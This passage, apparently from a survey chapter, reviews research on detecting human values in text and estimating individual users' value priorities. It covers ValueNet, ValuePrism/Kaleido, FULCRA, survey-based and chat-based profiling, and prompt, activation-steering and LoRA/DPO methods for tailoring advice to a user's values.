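The next table shows how two chatbots, GPT-2 and DialoGPT, did with and without the value reward. Hits@1 is the percentage of turns on which the model ranks the real human reply above the alternatives. Perplexity is lower, and better, when the model gives the real reply a higher probability. F1 here measures the word overlap between the generated reply and the real one. The second figure in each cell is for "revised" personas, which reword the original sentences or make them more general or specific.

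| Model | Hits@1 | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14.5 / 10.3 | 17.2 / 20.6 | 18.7 / 18.3 |
| GPT-2 with value reward | 16.4 / 12.2 | 16.8 / 20.0 | 18.8 / 17.9 |
| DialoGPT | 20.2 / 15.8 | 14.4 / 17.4 | 20.2 / 19.1 |
| DialoGPT with value reward | 21.0 / 18.8 | 13.8 / 17.0 | 20.2 / 19.8 |

GPT-2's F1 falls on revised personas, and F1 hardly changes for either model on the original ones, although Qiu and colleagues report an improvement on every metric. The gains in Hits@1 are more convincing, especially DialoGPT's three points on revised personas, where the model can rely less on repeating words from the persona and matching values may help.

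The researchers also claim the best perplexity and F1 results at the time. With the original personas, most of that lead comes from DialoGPT, which, even without the value reward, beat the previous best system's perplexity of 15.1 and F1 of 19.8.

The three metrics measure how close the replies are to what a human wrote, not whether they express the persona's values. The experiment also doesn't compare the value-based reward with one based on something else, such as similar wording. The gains could therefore come partly from rewarding any resemblance to the persona.

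In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues used EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 25,000 conversations about emotional situations. BERT had to identify which of 32 emotions a speaker felt, and its accuracy rose from 42.9% to 45.7% when it received the ten value scores as well as the text. The researchers then put the predicted emotion before the speaker's words, so that a chatbot received "proud I finally got promoted!" and could respond to the pride.

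This helped both chatbots, but the value scores accounted for most of the GPT model's gain and little of DialoGPT's larger one. DialoGPT's perplexity fell from 13.48 to 12.32 with emotions predicted without value scores, and to 12.12 with emotions predicted using them. The GPT model's perplexity fell from 14.74 to 14.46 and 14.01, respectively.

### Does a score reveal the speaker's priorities?

The Persona-Chat experiment makes some progress on guiding an agent's speech, although it fits the agent's replies to the agent's own persona, not to the user's values. A developer could replace the persona with a description of Omar, but the reward would then train the agent to talk like Omar, as though it were worried about losing a steady income. Omar wants advice from someone who understands this worry but doesn't necessarily share it.

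The evidence on estimating priorities consists of four sentences. From the value function's scores, Qiu and colleagues infer that someone who says "I miss mom" values benevolence, and that someone who mentions "forcing my daughter to sleep in her own bed" values power and conformity. The scores for "I forgot how to be happy" were all small, which they take as a sign that the model needs to get better at telling values apart. They did not compare any of these profiles with a questionnaire or the speaker's own view.

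Inferring a speaker's values from the situations they describe is also doubtful in principle. The labels record how a situation affects a value, and people often talk about a value because something threatens it. Suppose Omar writes "I'd lose my steady income" and Ruth writes "I finally turned down a steady income". Both sentences describe a loss of security, so a good value function should give both a score near −1. If an agent averaged such scores into a profile, Omar would seem to care little about security, although he wrote because he feared losing it. Similarly, the parent who forces her daughter to sleep alone might hate doing it.

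The paper's opening example better shows what a profile is for. A chatbot invites Jerry for a beer, and he replies that the idea is tempting but bad for their fitness. The chatbot should conclude that he prefers a healthy, disciplined life and suggest something else next time. The experiments don't test whether the value function lets a chatbot do this.

### Other ways of labelling values

Several other collections also label texts for values, but they differ in who labels the texts and what the labels record. Kiesel and colleagues asked crowdworkers which values lie behind short arguments. Their collection became the starting point for ValueEval, a series of competitions for programs that detect values. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, labelled by 66 experts. ValueEval used this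 collection in 2024.

Two other teams used the language model GPT-4. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had it list the values, rights and duties at stake in situations that people had typed into Delphi's public website. They trained a model called Kaleido on the resulting dataset, ValuePrism. In *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label other language models' answers to harmful questions.

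| Collection | Texts | Labels from | Values | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | 21,374 situations | Crowdworkers | One of ten per example | Promotes or hinders |
| Kiesel and colleagues | 5,270 arguments | Crowdworkers | 54 | None |
| ValuesML | 74,231 sentences | Experts | 19 | Attained, constrained or unclear |
| ValuePrism | 31,000 situations | GPT-4 | Free text | Supports, opposes or depends |
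| FULCRA | 5,000 answers by language models | GPT-4, with human corrections | 58, grouped into ten | Aligned or opposed |

### Separating relevance from direction

ValueNet uses a single number to show both whether a situation involves a value and whether it affects that value positively or negatively. Some researchers who reused the data separated these questions. *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (2023) merged the labels +1 and −1 into "relevant" and treated 0 as "not relevant". *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) describes one model for relevance and a second, trained only on examples labelled +1 or −1, for direction. With this two-model design, an agent can represent that security matters in a conversation even if it can't tell whether Omar's plan helps or harms security.

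Kaleido also scores a value's relevance separately from whether it counts for or against an action, and its scores change with context. For "Leticia kisses Marco", consent is relevant but could count for or against the kiss. If Marco doesn't agree, consent counts against it. If Marco is ill, health becomes relevant too.

Relevance seems harder to learn than direction. Human raters accepted about 92% of the directions given by the standard version of Kaleido, but its relevance scores correlated at only 0.30 with the share of people who considered a value relevant, based on 700 items with 18 judgments each. The training data may explain the difference. Its relevant values were those GPT-4 had listed for a situation, and its irrelevant values came from other situations. As Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, Kaleido mainly learned to predict what GPT-4 would list.

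The results of ValueEval 2024 show a similar gap for labels made by experts. According to Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), the page of the workshop that ran the competition, the best program had an average F1 of 0.39 for detecting which of the 19 values a sentence refers to. The best F1 for deciding whether a sentence presents a value as attained or constrained was 0.83. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the second task has only two possible answers and "attained" is the more common one. But 0.39 is still low, and the winning program scored zero on one of the values, humility.

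People also find it difficult to detect values in text. Agreement among the ValuesML experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.546 for the ten basic values and 0.486 for all nineteen. Perfect agreement is 1, and researchers often require at least 0.667. For example, one sentence was about changing a test to get more qualified drivers for school transport so that children arrive safely. One expert labelled it as concern for others and another as the security of society, and both interpretations are sensible.

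Scharfbillig and colleagues had other experts review such disagreements. Following written guidelines and earlier decisions, these experts chose a label, changed the marked passage or discarded the label. This keeps many difficult sentences that ValueNet's filter would have removed. The final label still usually represents one interpretation, and the team describes its labels as approximations guided by theory.

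ValuesML also provides evidence that people mention values when those values are under threat. Most values were labeled "attained" more often than "constrained", but security was the exception. Scharfbillig and colleagues suggest that politicians and journalists often invoke security by describing dangers. A party that constantly warns about crime would get many "constrained" labels for security, but that wouldn't mean it considers security unimportant. The same applies to Omar's worries about his income.

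### Free text or a fixed list

ValuePrism has no fixed list of values, so its labels can be much more specific than Schwartz's. For "Gambling with my boss", Kaleido lists professionalism, loyalty, personal enjoyment and financial well-being. An agent could use such phrases directly in a reply, but it would have to put "achievement" or "conformity" in more specific terms first.

Sorensen and colleagues had crowdworkers check a tenth of the dataset. All three workers considered an item good in 91% of cases, and they suggested missing items only 0.35% of the time. The low rate of suggestions is weaker evidence of completeness than it appears, because thinking of a missing value takes more effort than approving a list. They also showed 683 items to 613 Americans chosen for their varied backgrounds and found no statistically significant differences between groups in how often they agreed with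 the items.

ValuePrism's free-text values are hard for an agent to use in modeling a user because there are about 4,200 different ones, far too many to ask somebody about, and they don't correspond to questionnaire scores. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) addresses this by using a language model to map each item to the ten Schwartz values. Ten psychologists checked 3,000 of the results.

The other drawback is repetition. Kaleido lists rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and a duty to follow traffic laws as three separate objections to driving at the maximum speed of the road. These are nearly the same objection, and it isn't valid if "maximum speed" means the speed limit.

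### Adding up the values

Repetition matters because Sorensen and colleagues also use Kaleido to reach an overall verdict on an action *a*. They multiply each item's relevance by its direction and add up the results:

*V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)*

*R(v|a)* is the relevance of item *v*, and *V(v|a)* is positive if the item supports the action and negative if it opposes it. For leaving the family firm, the calculation might look like this:

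| Item | Relevance | Direction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.9 | +0.9 | +0.81 |
| Financial security | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.72 |
| Loyalty to family | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.42 |
| Sum | | | −0.33 |

The sum is slightly against leaving. Users can give an item a weight of zero if they don't want it to count. If Ruth does this for loyalty to family, the sum becomes +0.09 and the verdict changes. She can see why it changed, which she couldn't tell from Delphi's single verdict. But if "job stability" were a separate item, the program would count much of the same concern twice.

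This is the closest any of these systems comes to using an individual's priorities, but Ruth has to supply the weights herself. Without them, the sum treats every relevant item as equally important to everyone. The method also predicts common opinion poorly in some cases. On actions from Social Chemistry, it chose the right label out of three 48.2% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would give 46.7%. Adjusting the outputs to suit the dataset raised this to 63.0%, well below Delphi's 78.0%. The method did better on Moral Stories, choosing correctly between two labels 75.4% of the time.

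Conflict between the items can be informative even when their sum is not. Sorensen and colleagues found that Kaleido's verdicts were less certain for situations that people consider ambiguous or controversial. An agent could treat this uncertainty as a sign that the answer depends on the user's priorities and that it should ask about them.

### Comparing an answer with a target

FULCRA deals more directly with guiding what an agent says, because it labels language models' answers. In one example, somebody asks how much hitmen cost. A warning that hiring one is illegal, with an offer of help, gets +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. An answer that quotes prices gets +1 for achievement, because it completes the task, and −1 for conformity and security.

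GPT-4 labelled each answer five times with different instructions, and the majority label was used. When the five labels differed too much, three people with master's degrees in psychology chose the label. Yao and colleagues then trained models to predict the ten scores, and the best one was right 83.2% of the time. Accuracy was 94.4% for stimulation, but few of the answers involve that value, so a model could do well by nearly always predicting 0. For benevolence, which is common in the data, accuracy was only 63.0%. The overall figure therefore doesn't show that the task is easier than ValueNet's.

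Yao and colleagues propose training a model to reduce the distance between the scores of its answers and a target set of scores. They suggest the target could come from experts, a survey of a country or one user's questionnaire. Suppose Omar's target is +1 for security and conformity and 0 for everything else. The straight-line distance from his target is 1 for the helpful answer about hitmen and 3 for the price list, so training would favour the helpful answer.

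The same target is a problem when a question has nothing to do with Omar's values. If he asks how many kilometres away a town is, a plain answer scores 0 on every value and is about 1.4 from his target. Adding a warning about road safety would score +1 for security and reduce the distance to 1. Training on distance alone would reward the agent for bringing up security in every conversation. To avoid this, the agent would have to estimate which values a question involves before comparing its answer with the target. Yao and colleagues did not test the method with a target taken from an individual user.

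## Estimating one user's value priorities

To weigh a move away from the family firm as Omar would, an agent needs an estimate of his value priorities. The standard questionnaire would supply one, but few users will answer 57 questions before asking for advice. Researchers have therefore tried to predict people's values from other evidence:

| Evidence | What the user provides | What the program produces | How researchers tested it |
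|---|---|---|---|
| Past judgments | Comments on other people's conduct | A prediction of the user's verdict on another case | Against the user's real verdicts |
| Stated values | Some survey answers or ratings | A prediction of the user's other answers | Against answers the program had not seen |
| Ordinary chat | Weeks of casual conversation | Estimated questionnaire answers | Against the user's own answers and opinion |
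| Direct questions | Answers in a conversation about goals and values | A description of the user that both sides have discussed | In focus groups that considered example dialogues |

These scores show how much each kind of evidence adds to what a program could guess without knowing anything about the user, but they don't show which kind is best, because the tests measure different things.

### Past judgments

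Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, studied 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 members of r/AmItheAsshole. Their models read the title of a post and predicted whether a particular member would say that its author was in the wrong:

*P(verdict | case, person, the person's other comments)*

One of their simplest methods turns each of the person's other comments into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the lists. The next table compares this method's accuracy with that of a model given only an ID number for each person. The rows differ in what the researchers kept out of the training data.

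| New to the model | Always predicting "not in the wrong" | ID number only | Average of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the verdict itself | 70% | 85.1% | 86.1% |
| The person | 70% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| The case | 71% | 66.7% | 66.5% |

A new person's ID number contains no information about them, yet the model still predicts 84.3% of verdicts correctly, presumably by learning how other members judged the same case. Including the new person's own comments raises accuracy by less than two percentage points.

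The bottom row describes an agent's usual position, because users ask about their own situations, which nobody else has judged. Here both models were less accurate than a program that always predicted "not in the wrong". The most accurate method, which puts a random sample of the person's comments in front of the case, reached 69.6%, still below that baseline. The models had learned something, however, because they scored 53 to 56% on macro F1, compared with 50% for the baseline. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the two verdicts, so the rarer verdict counts equally.

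Plepi and colleagues conclude that personal information helps most when the people in conflict are close. A model given each person's past comments had a macro F1 of 59.2% on conflicts between strangers or co-workers and 65.7% on family conflicts. But the gap was similar for a model given only an ID number for each person (58.9% and 64.5%). The comparison includes no model without personal information, so family conflicts may simply be easier to predict.

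Lee and Goldwasser (2022), in *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media*, tried to show which past comments matter for a new case. They chose the 30 members who had commented most on the forum's posts in Social Chemistry, and built a model that works as follows:

1. It sorts cases into 20 topics. For each member and topic, it keeps the six comments with the most words from a dictionary of moral vocabulary.
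2. When a new case arrives, it gives more weight to the member's comments that seem most relevant to it.
3. It uses these comments to weight five rules of thumb about the case. Many cases had rules on only one side, so the researchers added reversed versions, such as "It is not okay" in place of "It is okay".
4. It combines the weighted rules with the case and predicts whether the member will find the behaviour acceptable.

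For example, one member urged people in several comments to take better care of their pets, while another described attacks by trusted family dogs. Their comments suggest that they would disagree about someone who refuses to give up a pet that is affecting the health of a partner's daughter.

Training a separate classifier for each member on the case alone gave a macro F1 of 58.61%. Adding rules of thumb raised the score to 59.66%, while adding past comments instead raised it to 60.83%. The full model scored 61.05%. Replacing the comments with random starting values lowered the score to 59.16%, so the model's larger size does not explain all of the improvement.

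Personal history therefore improves predictions based on the text of the case, but only by about two and a half points, even for people who had each left hundreds of verdicts. Most users will give an agent much less history than that.

### Stated values

People's answers to surveys about their own values are a more direct source. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tests how well some of a person's answers predict the rest. Its dataset, IndieValueCatalog, restates 253 questions from the World Values Survey as simple statements, such as "I feel very secure these days", and records which ones each of 93,279 respondents chose.

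For each of 800 respondents, a model read up to 200 of the person's statements and chose the most likely answer to each of 39 other questions. The researchers repeated this with three different sets of questions. In the easier version of the test, the model only had to get the general direction right, such as secure or insecure. In the harder version, it also had to get the degree right, such as "very" or "quite" secure.

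| Method | Direction correct | Exact answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| Most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o with no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o with demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o with 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
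| Llama-3.1-8B trained on other respondents | 74.7% | 60.6% |

The other general-purpose models that Jiang and colleagues tested also got between 55% and 65% of directions right. GPT-4o improved when it had the person's answers, and 50 answers produced most of the gain (60.6%). But even with 200 answers, it did slightly worse than a program that predicted the most popular answer for everyone.

The last two rows show that GPT-4o did not extract all the useful information in the answers. Predictions based on the most common choice among respondents who had answered similarly were right 73.7% of the time, nearly nine points better than predicting the most popular answer. The models tested are from 2024, and newer ones may make better use of the same evidence. A developer who relies on a general-purpose model should still compare its accuracy with that of the most popular answer, because 63%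 accuracy can be mistaken for evidence that the model has captured the individual's priorities.

Accuracy also depended on the topic. Giving GPT-4o 200 of a person's answers raised its accuracy from 37% to 73% on religious values but left it at 58% on economic values. The gain on religious values probably came from the person's other answers about religion among the 200. An agent may therefore predict Omar's religious values well but his feelings about financial risk poorly.

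### Profiles written as text

Two hundred survey answers are hard for a user to check. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compressed such evidence into a short description in ordinary language. One language model reads some of a person's ratings and describes the values that could explain them. Another model, trained for the task, uses the description to predict the person's other ratings.

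To measure how much a description helps, the researchers used the model's loss, −ln *P*(actual answer), averaged over many answers. The information in a description is the amount by which it reduces the loss:

*information = loss without the description − loss with it*

Suppose that the model gives the following probabilities to an answer that Omar actually gave:

| What the model has | Probability | Loss | Information |
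|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 50% | 0.69 | None |
| A written profile of Omar | 70% | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| The past ratings behind the profile | 80% | 0.22 | 0.47 |

The profile keeps 0.34 / 0.47, or about 72%, of the information in the ratings. Sorensen and colleagues found that the best profiles kept more than 70% in each of their four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgments. These percentages are relative to the information in a person's past ratings, so if those ratings predict little about the person's answers, a profile that keeps 70% of their information will still predict poorly.

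The quality of the profile also depended on which model wrote it. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro helped in all four datasets, but those written by two smaller models did not help predict toxicity ratings.

A developer can also use a few shared profiles instead of one for each person. For toxicity and political opinions, assigning everyone to one of two profiles kept more than half of the usable information, and eight profiles did about as well as individual ones. Moral judgments were harder to group. Shared profiles would be a sensible fallback for an agent that has only a few answers from Omar, since choosing among eight descriptions takes less evidence than writing a new one.

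### How much demographics add

Inferring a user's values from age, sex, nationality or religion would be easier, but the evidence for it is mixed. In IndieValueCatalog, demographic statements alone helped GPT-4o about as much as 50 answers about values. Adding the demographic statements to those answers produced only a small, statistically insignificant gain.

Sorensen and colleagues found that demographics usually helped very little, except in the survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. Demographics may have been more useful in the World Values Survey because they captured large differences between societies in the more than 70 countries it covers. If so, they would be less useful for telling Ruth from Omar, who work in the same kind of business and could share a nationality, age and religion.

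Even an accurate group average can mislead an agent about an individual. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) recommends using demographic labels only to define and check groups, because labels don't explain why a particular person holds a belief. It also warns that dividing people too finely can produce artificial differences when evidence is thin.

### Ordinary chat

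Surveys and forum verdicts ask people to judge something, but Yun and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's values from conversations that weren't about values. For about a month, 20 participants chatted with Day, a chatbot instructed to act like a curious friend. Each participant wrote an average of 159 messages about topics such as work, food and family. The participants came from varied cultural backgrounds, but all were in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks.

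Each participant also filled in the 57-item questionnaire for the refined Schwartz values. A language model then read the person's chats and answered the same items on their behalf. Its answers matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and were within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. Across the values, its scores correlated moderately with the participants' own (about 0.58).

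The 63.6% is less impressive than it sounds, because picking one of the six answers at random would be within a point between 33% and 50% of the time, depending on how people answered. Always answering 5 would be within a point of every 4, 5 and 6. A better test is whether the model's estimates were higher for participants who cared more about a value. The last column of the next table measures this agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

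| Value | Same answer | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Self-direction (thought) | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |
| Security (personal) | 23.8% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Security (societal) | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |

For independent thought, the model's guesses were usually close but told participants apart almost not at all. Most participants probably rated it highly, so a high guess was likely to be close for any of them. Each row is based on only about 60 answers, and the exact figures would change with a different group.

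Participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which came from the questionnaire and which the model had inferred from their chats. Three quarters chose the questionnaire chart. Of those who preferred the model's chart, one realised that she had misread some of the questions, and another said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale. The questionnaire is therefore an imperfect standard, and some of the errors attributed to the model may have come from how participants answered it.

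In another test, participants rated answers a model had written in their name. On questions they had chosen themselves, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83 out of 6 for being "like me", and answers based only on their 19 questionnaire scores averaged 4.62. A month of chats had little advantage over a roughly 20-minute questionnaire, although the chats supplied personal details that made the answers more convincing. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values.

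Some of these inferences were wrong. One participant rated the security of his country 5, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. The model also gave wealth a 2 for a participant who had eaten a cheap kebab, though he rated it 5. It gave wanting to avoid shame a 6 for a participant who said "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist", but she rated this 3 because she didn't much care what others thought of her.

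### One question, two explanations

The participant who spoke of embarrassment was describing a feeling, which the model mistakenly classified as a goal. People can bring up a topic for reasons unrelated to their priorities, as with the remarks about lost income that ValueNet would give the same score.

Suppose Omar and Ruth both ask an agent how secure their jobs are. Omar often worries about security, while Ruth is asking because her firm has just announced layoffs. An agent that considers only the question would raise its estimate of how much each of them values security by the same amount.

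Bayes' rule shows how much the question should count:

*P(values security | asks) = P(asks | values security) × P(values security) / P(asks)*

Assume that 40% of users rank security high. The other figures below are also invented for illustration:

| The user's job | Asks, if security ranks high | Asks, if it doesn't | Chance that security ranks high, given that the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of trouble | 20% | 5% | 73% |
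| Layoffs announced | 90% | 80% | 43% |

When a user's job is safe, the question is good evidence that they care about security, because mostly people who do would ask it. When layoffs are coming, nearly everyone asks, so the estimate barely moves from 40%. If the agent doesn't know whether the user's job is safe, and one user in ten faces layoffs, the right estimate is 59%. That is too low for Omar, whose job is safe, and too high for Ruth, who faces layoffs.

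More conversation may not solve this. If Ruth asks ten questions about redundancy pay in the same week, the layoffs explain all of them. An agent that counted each question as new evidence would become increasingly certain of something false. Asking "Has something happened at work?" would be more useful, since the answer would move the estimate to either 73% or 43%.

It is also harder to tell from chat than from a questionnaire which values someone cares about least, because people may never mention a value they take for granted. An agent should therefore record "no evidence" separately from "not important".

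### Asking the user

Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment Dialogues*, propose that users work out what they need together with the support agents that help them exercise, eat better or take medicine. In their example, John tells his agent that he doesn't like his exercise schedule. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation. John replies that he only wants more variety, and asks it to add swimming. If the agent had relied on his skipped sessions alone, it might have concluded that he no longer cared about exercise.

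Chen and colleagues distinguish three problems. The agent's help may not match what the user needs, its description of the user may not match how users see themselves, or users may not be acting as they would like to. The third problem limits what an agent can learn from behaviour, because behavioural data describes what people have done and do now, while someone who asks for help with a habit wants to change it. Direct conversation lets users state goals and values that would be hard to infer from data, and lets the agent explain its advice in terms of those goals and values.

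So far, these arguments are based more on reasoning than on experiments. The researchers showed focus groups several situations in which an agent's help no longer suited the user, along with dialogues for resolving them. From the discussions, they developed suggestions for designing such dialogues and a model of how the dialogues affect users. The study explored people's opinions and expectations but did not test whether a dialogue gives an agent a more accurate profile than a questionnaire or a month of chat.

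Direct questions also take the user's time, so an agent has to choose them well. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, offer some evidence on how to do this, although they studied groups such as countries and political parties rather than individuals. Their program predicts a group's answers to many questions by looking for the set of answers that fit together best, then identifies the questions whose predicted answers are least certain. For groups that the model's training data covered poorly, human answers to these questions improved the predictions more than the same number of human answers to arbitrary questions.

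If the same holds for individuals, an agent should ask Omar whether he would accept two lean years in return for running his own business, rather than whether he cares about security, which he has already mentioned five times. His answer would tell the agent more because it would show how he weighs security against independence, which bears directly on the decision he faces.

### Uncertainty, change and correction

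For each value, an agent could store its estimate of the user's priority, its confidence in that estimate, and the statements the estimate is based on. A profile that lists only "security: high" doesn't show whether the estimate comes from a questionnaire or a single remark. When confidence is low, the agent could ask the user a question or offer advice that doesn't depend on how highly the user ranks that value.

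An agent also needs to stop relying on evidence that is out of date. Schwartz's values are fairly stable over a person's life, but circumstances change quickly. Yun and colleagues describe a participant who chatted during stressful exams, and warn that a profile can record such a temporary state as a permanent trait. An agent could reduce this risk by storing circumstances separately from values. Once Ruth's job is safe, it should delete "facing layoffs" from her record and not leave her security score raised. Evidence about Omar's values should count for longer, but a new child or a serious illness would be a good reason to ask him about them again.

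The user should be able to see, correct and delete anything the agent infers about them. Yun and colleagues argue that systems which infer values should make the inference visible, limited and reversible. Plepi and colleagues recommend telling people how a system uses their data and letting them opt out of automated decisions based on such inferences. Consent and the misuse of profiles raise further problems. Correction is also necessary for accuracy, because the user often knows a fact that the agent lacks.

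A written profile is easier to correct than a list of hidden numbers. Omar can replace "avoids risk" with "avoids risks to the family's income". Sorensen and colleagues found that their prediction model changed its answers in understandable ways when the meaning of a profile changed.

People who are shown a profile may not correct its mistakes. The participant who had rated his country's security 5 read the model's explanation for its rating of 2 and began to agree with it: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent. To guard against this, Yun and colleagues suggest asking for the user's own view first, then showing the reasons for and against each inference, its uncertainty, and the messages it was based on.

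Users can be wrong about themselves too. One participant rated caring for nature 5, saw that the model had given it 2, and admitted that she did little about it. Her rating describes what she considers important, while the model's describes what she talks about and does. If an agent replaced her rating with its own, it would lose a goal she might want help with. Chen and colleagues treat what the user says in conversation as the primary source and think advice should start from there. If Omar deletes "security first" because he wants to become bolder, the agent should accept the change, but it can still ask how he coped the last time his income fell.

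## Adapting a single reply to a user's values

An agent with a profile of Omar's value priorities still has to choose which of them should shape a particular reply. ValueNet's reward fitted a chatbot's replies to the chatbot's own persona. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system instead fits replies to the user, first selecting values that are relevant to the question and important to the user.

They aim to match the values that a reply emphasises to the user's priorities, which is a narrower goal than giving good advice. They don't try to predict what the user would choose or to make the user agree with the reply.

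### Selecting two values

A language model reads the question and gives each of the nineteen Schwartz values a relevance score: 1 if the value is central, 0.5 if it is partly involved and 0 if it is irrelevant. The program then multiplies this by the user's centred questionnaire score:

*selection score = user's centred score × relevance to the question*

The two values with the highest selection scores become the targets for the reply. If every value has a relevance of 0, as with a purely factual question, the program leaves the reply unchanged.

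The next table applies the rule to the job question, using the scores from Ruth's and Omar's short questionnaires and invented relevance scores.

| Value | Relevance | Ruth's centred score | Ruth's selection score | Omar's centred score | Omar's selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction (action) | 1 | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Security (personal) | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
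| Stimulation | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| Tradition | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |

Omar's targets are security and tradition. When the program puts the targets in a prompt, it also lists up to two relevant values with negative scores as lower priorities. For Omar, these are stimulation and self-direction. A reply written for him might therefore focus on how long his savings would last and what leaving would mean for the family.

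Ruth's first target is self-direction, but none of her other values has a positive score. Security and stimulation both score zero, and on the full questionnaire every irrelevant value would too. If the program happened to pick security, the prompt would state that Ruth strongly values it, and she could get the same warning about lost income as Omar.

Some users will have no positive scores. Suppose Omar asks about travelling alone for a year, and the only relevant values are self-direction and stimulation, which both have negative scores for him. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's formula ranks all nineteen values, so the irrelevant ones, which score zero, would rank highest, and the reply might promote one of them, such as humility. Their appendix instead describes choosing only among relevant values. The prompt would then present self-direction and stimulation as things Omar strongly values, and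 could also list them as his lower priorities. Poole and Jahanbakhsh state no rule for these cases, though their code may contain one. The simplest solution would be to select only values with positive scores, even if that leaves one target or none.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the rule also assumes a question involves the same values for everyone. Leaving the firm might involve tradition for Omar, whose grandfather founded it, but not for Ruth.

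### Three ways to apply the selected values

The simplest method is to name the values in the prompt. The prompt defines the two target values, states that the user strongly values them, and instructs the model to put them ahead of the user's lower priorities without naming any of these values in its reply.

The second method, activation steering, changes the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Poole and Jahanbakhsh looked for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to each value. They ran the model on pairs of short replies to the same scenario, one that expresses the value and one that doesn't, with about 137 pairs per value. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main direction of variation in a set of numbers, on the differences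 between the paired activations. The result is one vector per value and layer. While the model writes, the program adds the vectors for the two selected values:

*h ← h + α × (v₁ + v₂)*

Here *h* stands for the activations at one layer, *v₁* and *v₂* are the two vectors, and *α* is the steering strength. The researchers set *α* to 1 and applied each vector to six middle-to-late layers. They chose these settings by weighting the increase in the target values and the quality of the reasoning equally. In *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), which steers models towards Chinese social values, scores dropped sharply at strengths above 1, although a strength of 1 doesn't mean the same thing in every system.

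The third method trains a small add-on, or adapter, for each value and leaves the original model unchanged. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which in its standard form adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix of the model's weights:

*W′ = W + (a / r) × B × A*

*W* is the original matrix, *B* and *A* are the matrices that training adjusts, *r* is their shorter dimension (16 here) and *a* is a scaling constant (32). If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains almost 17 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together contain about 131,000.

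The researchers trained the adapters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of contrasting replies to the same question. Its standard loss is:

*loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(y⁺|x) / P₀(y⁺|x)) − log(P(y⁻|x) / P₀(y⁻|x))])*

For a question *x*, *y⁺* is the reply that expresses the value and *y⁻* is the one that doesn't. *P* is the probability the adapted model gives a reply, *P₀* is the probability the original model gives it, and the constant *β* controls how strongly changes from the original model affect the loss. The function σ is the one that turned utility differences into probabilities in the ETHICS benchmark. Before training, the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of a reply that stresses security and halves that of its counterpart, the loss falls to 0.41 when *β* is 0.5.

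Adapters trained on the short replies produced advice that was too brief to deal with the trade-offs, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand the examples into full answers. To adapt a reply to a user, the program combines the adapters for the two selected values, so nineteen adapters can serve every user without a separately trained model for each. A prompt works with any model, but adapters and activation steering require access to the model's internals, which companies that offer models only through an online service usually don't give.

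### The experiment

To test these methods, Poole and Jahanbakhsh used language models to write and check 1,501 first-person scenarios. Each involves two values from different higher-order groups and ends with an open request for advice. In one, someone has been offered a funded six-month residency to produce a series about street vendors, but they organise medication deliveries for elderly neighbours and help a sister with newborn twins. The researchers used most of the scenarios for training and held back 132 for the final test.

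The profiles came from 959 Americans who had filled in the 57-item questionnaire. The researchers chose 152 profiles that differed from one another as much as possible, with eight for each possible top-ranked value. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, to answer every test scenario for every profile, which gave 20,064 replies for each personalised version. They instructed the model to clearly recommend one side in two to four sentences.

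GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each reply expressed each value, from 1 to 6. The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation between these ratings and the user's scores, counting only the values relevant to the scenario. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed. Omar's order for the job question is security, tradition, self-direction, stimulation. A reply that swapped the middle two would score 0.8, and one that put self-direction and stimulation ahead of security and tradition would score −0.6.

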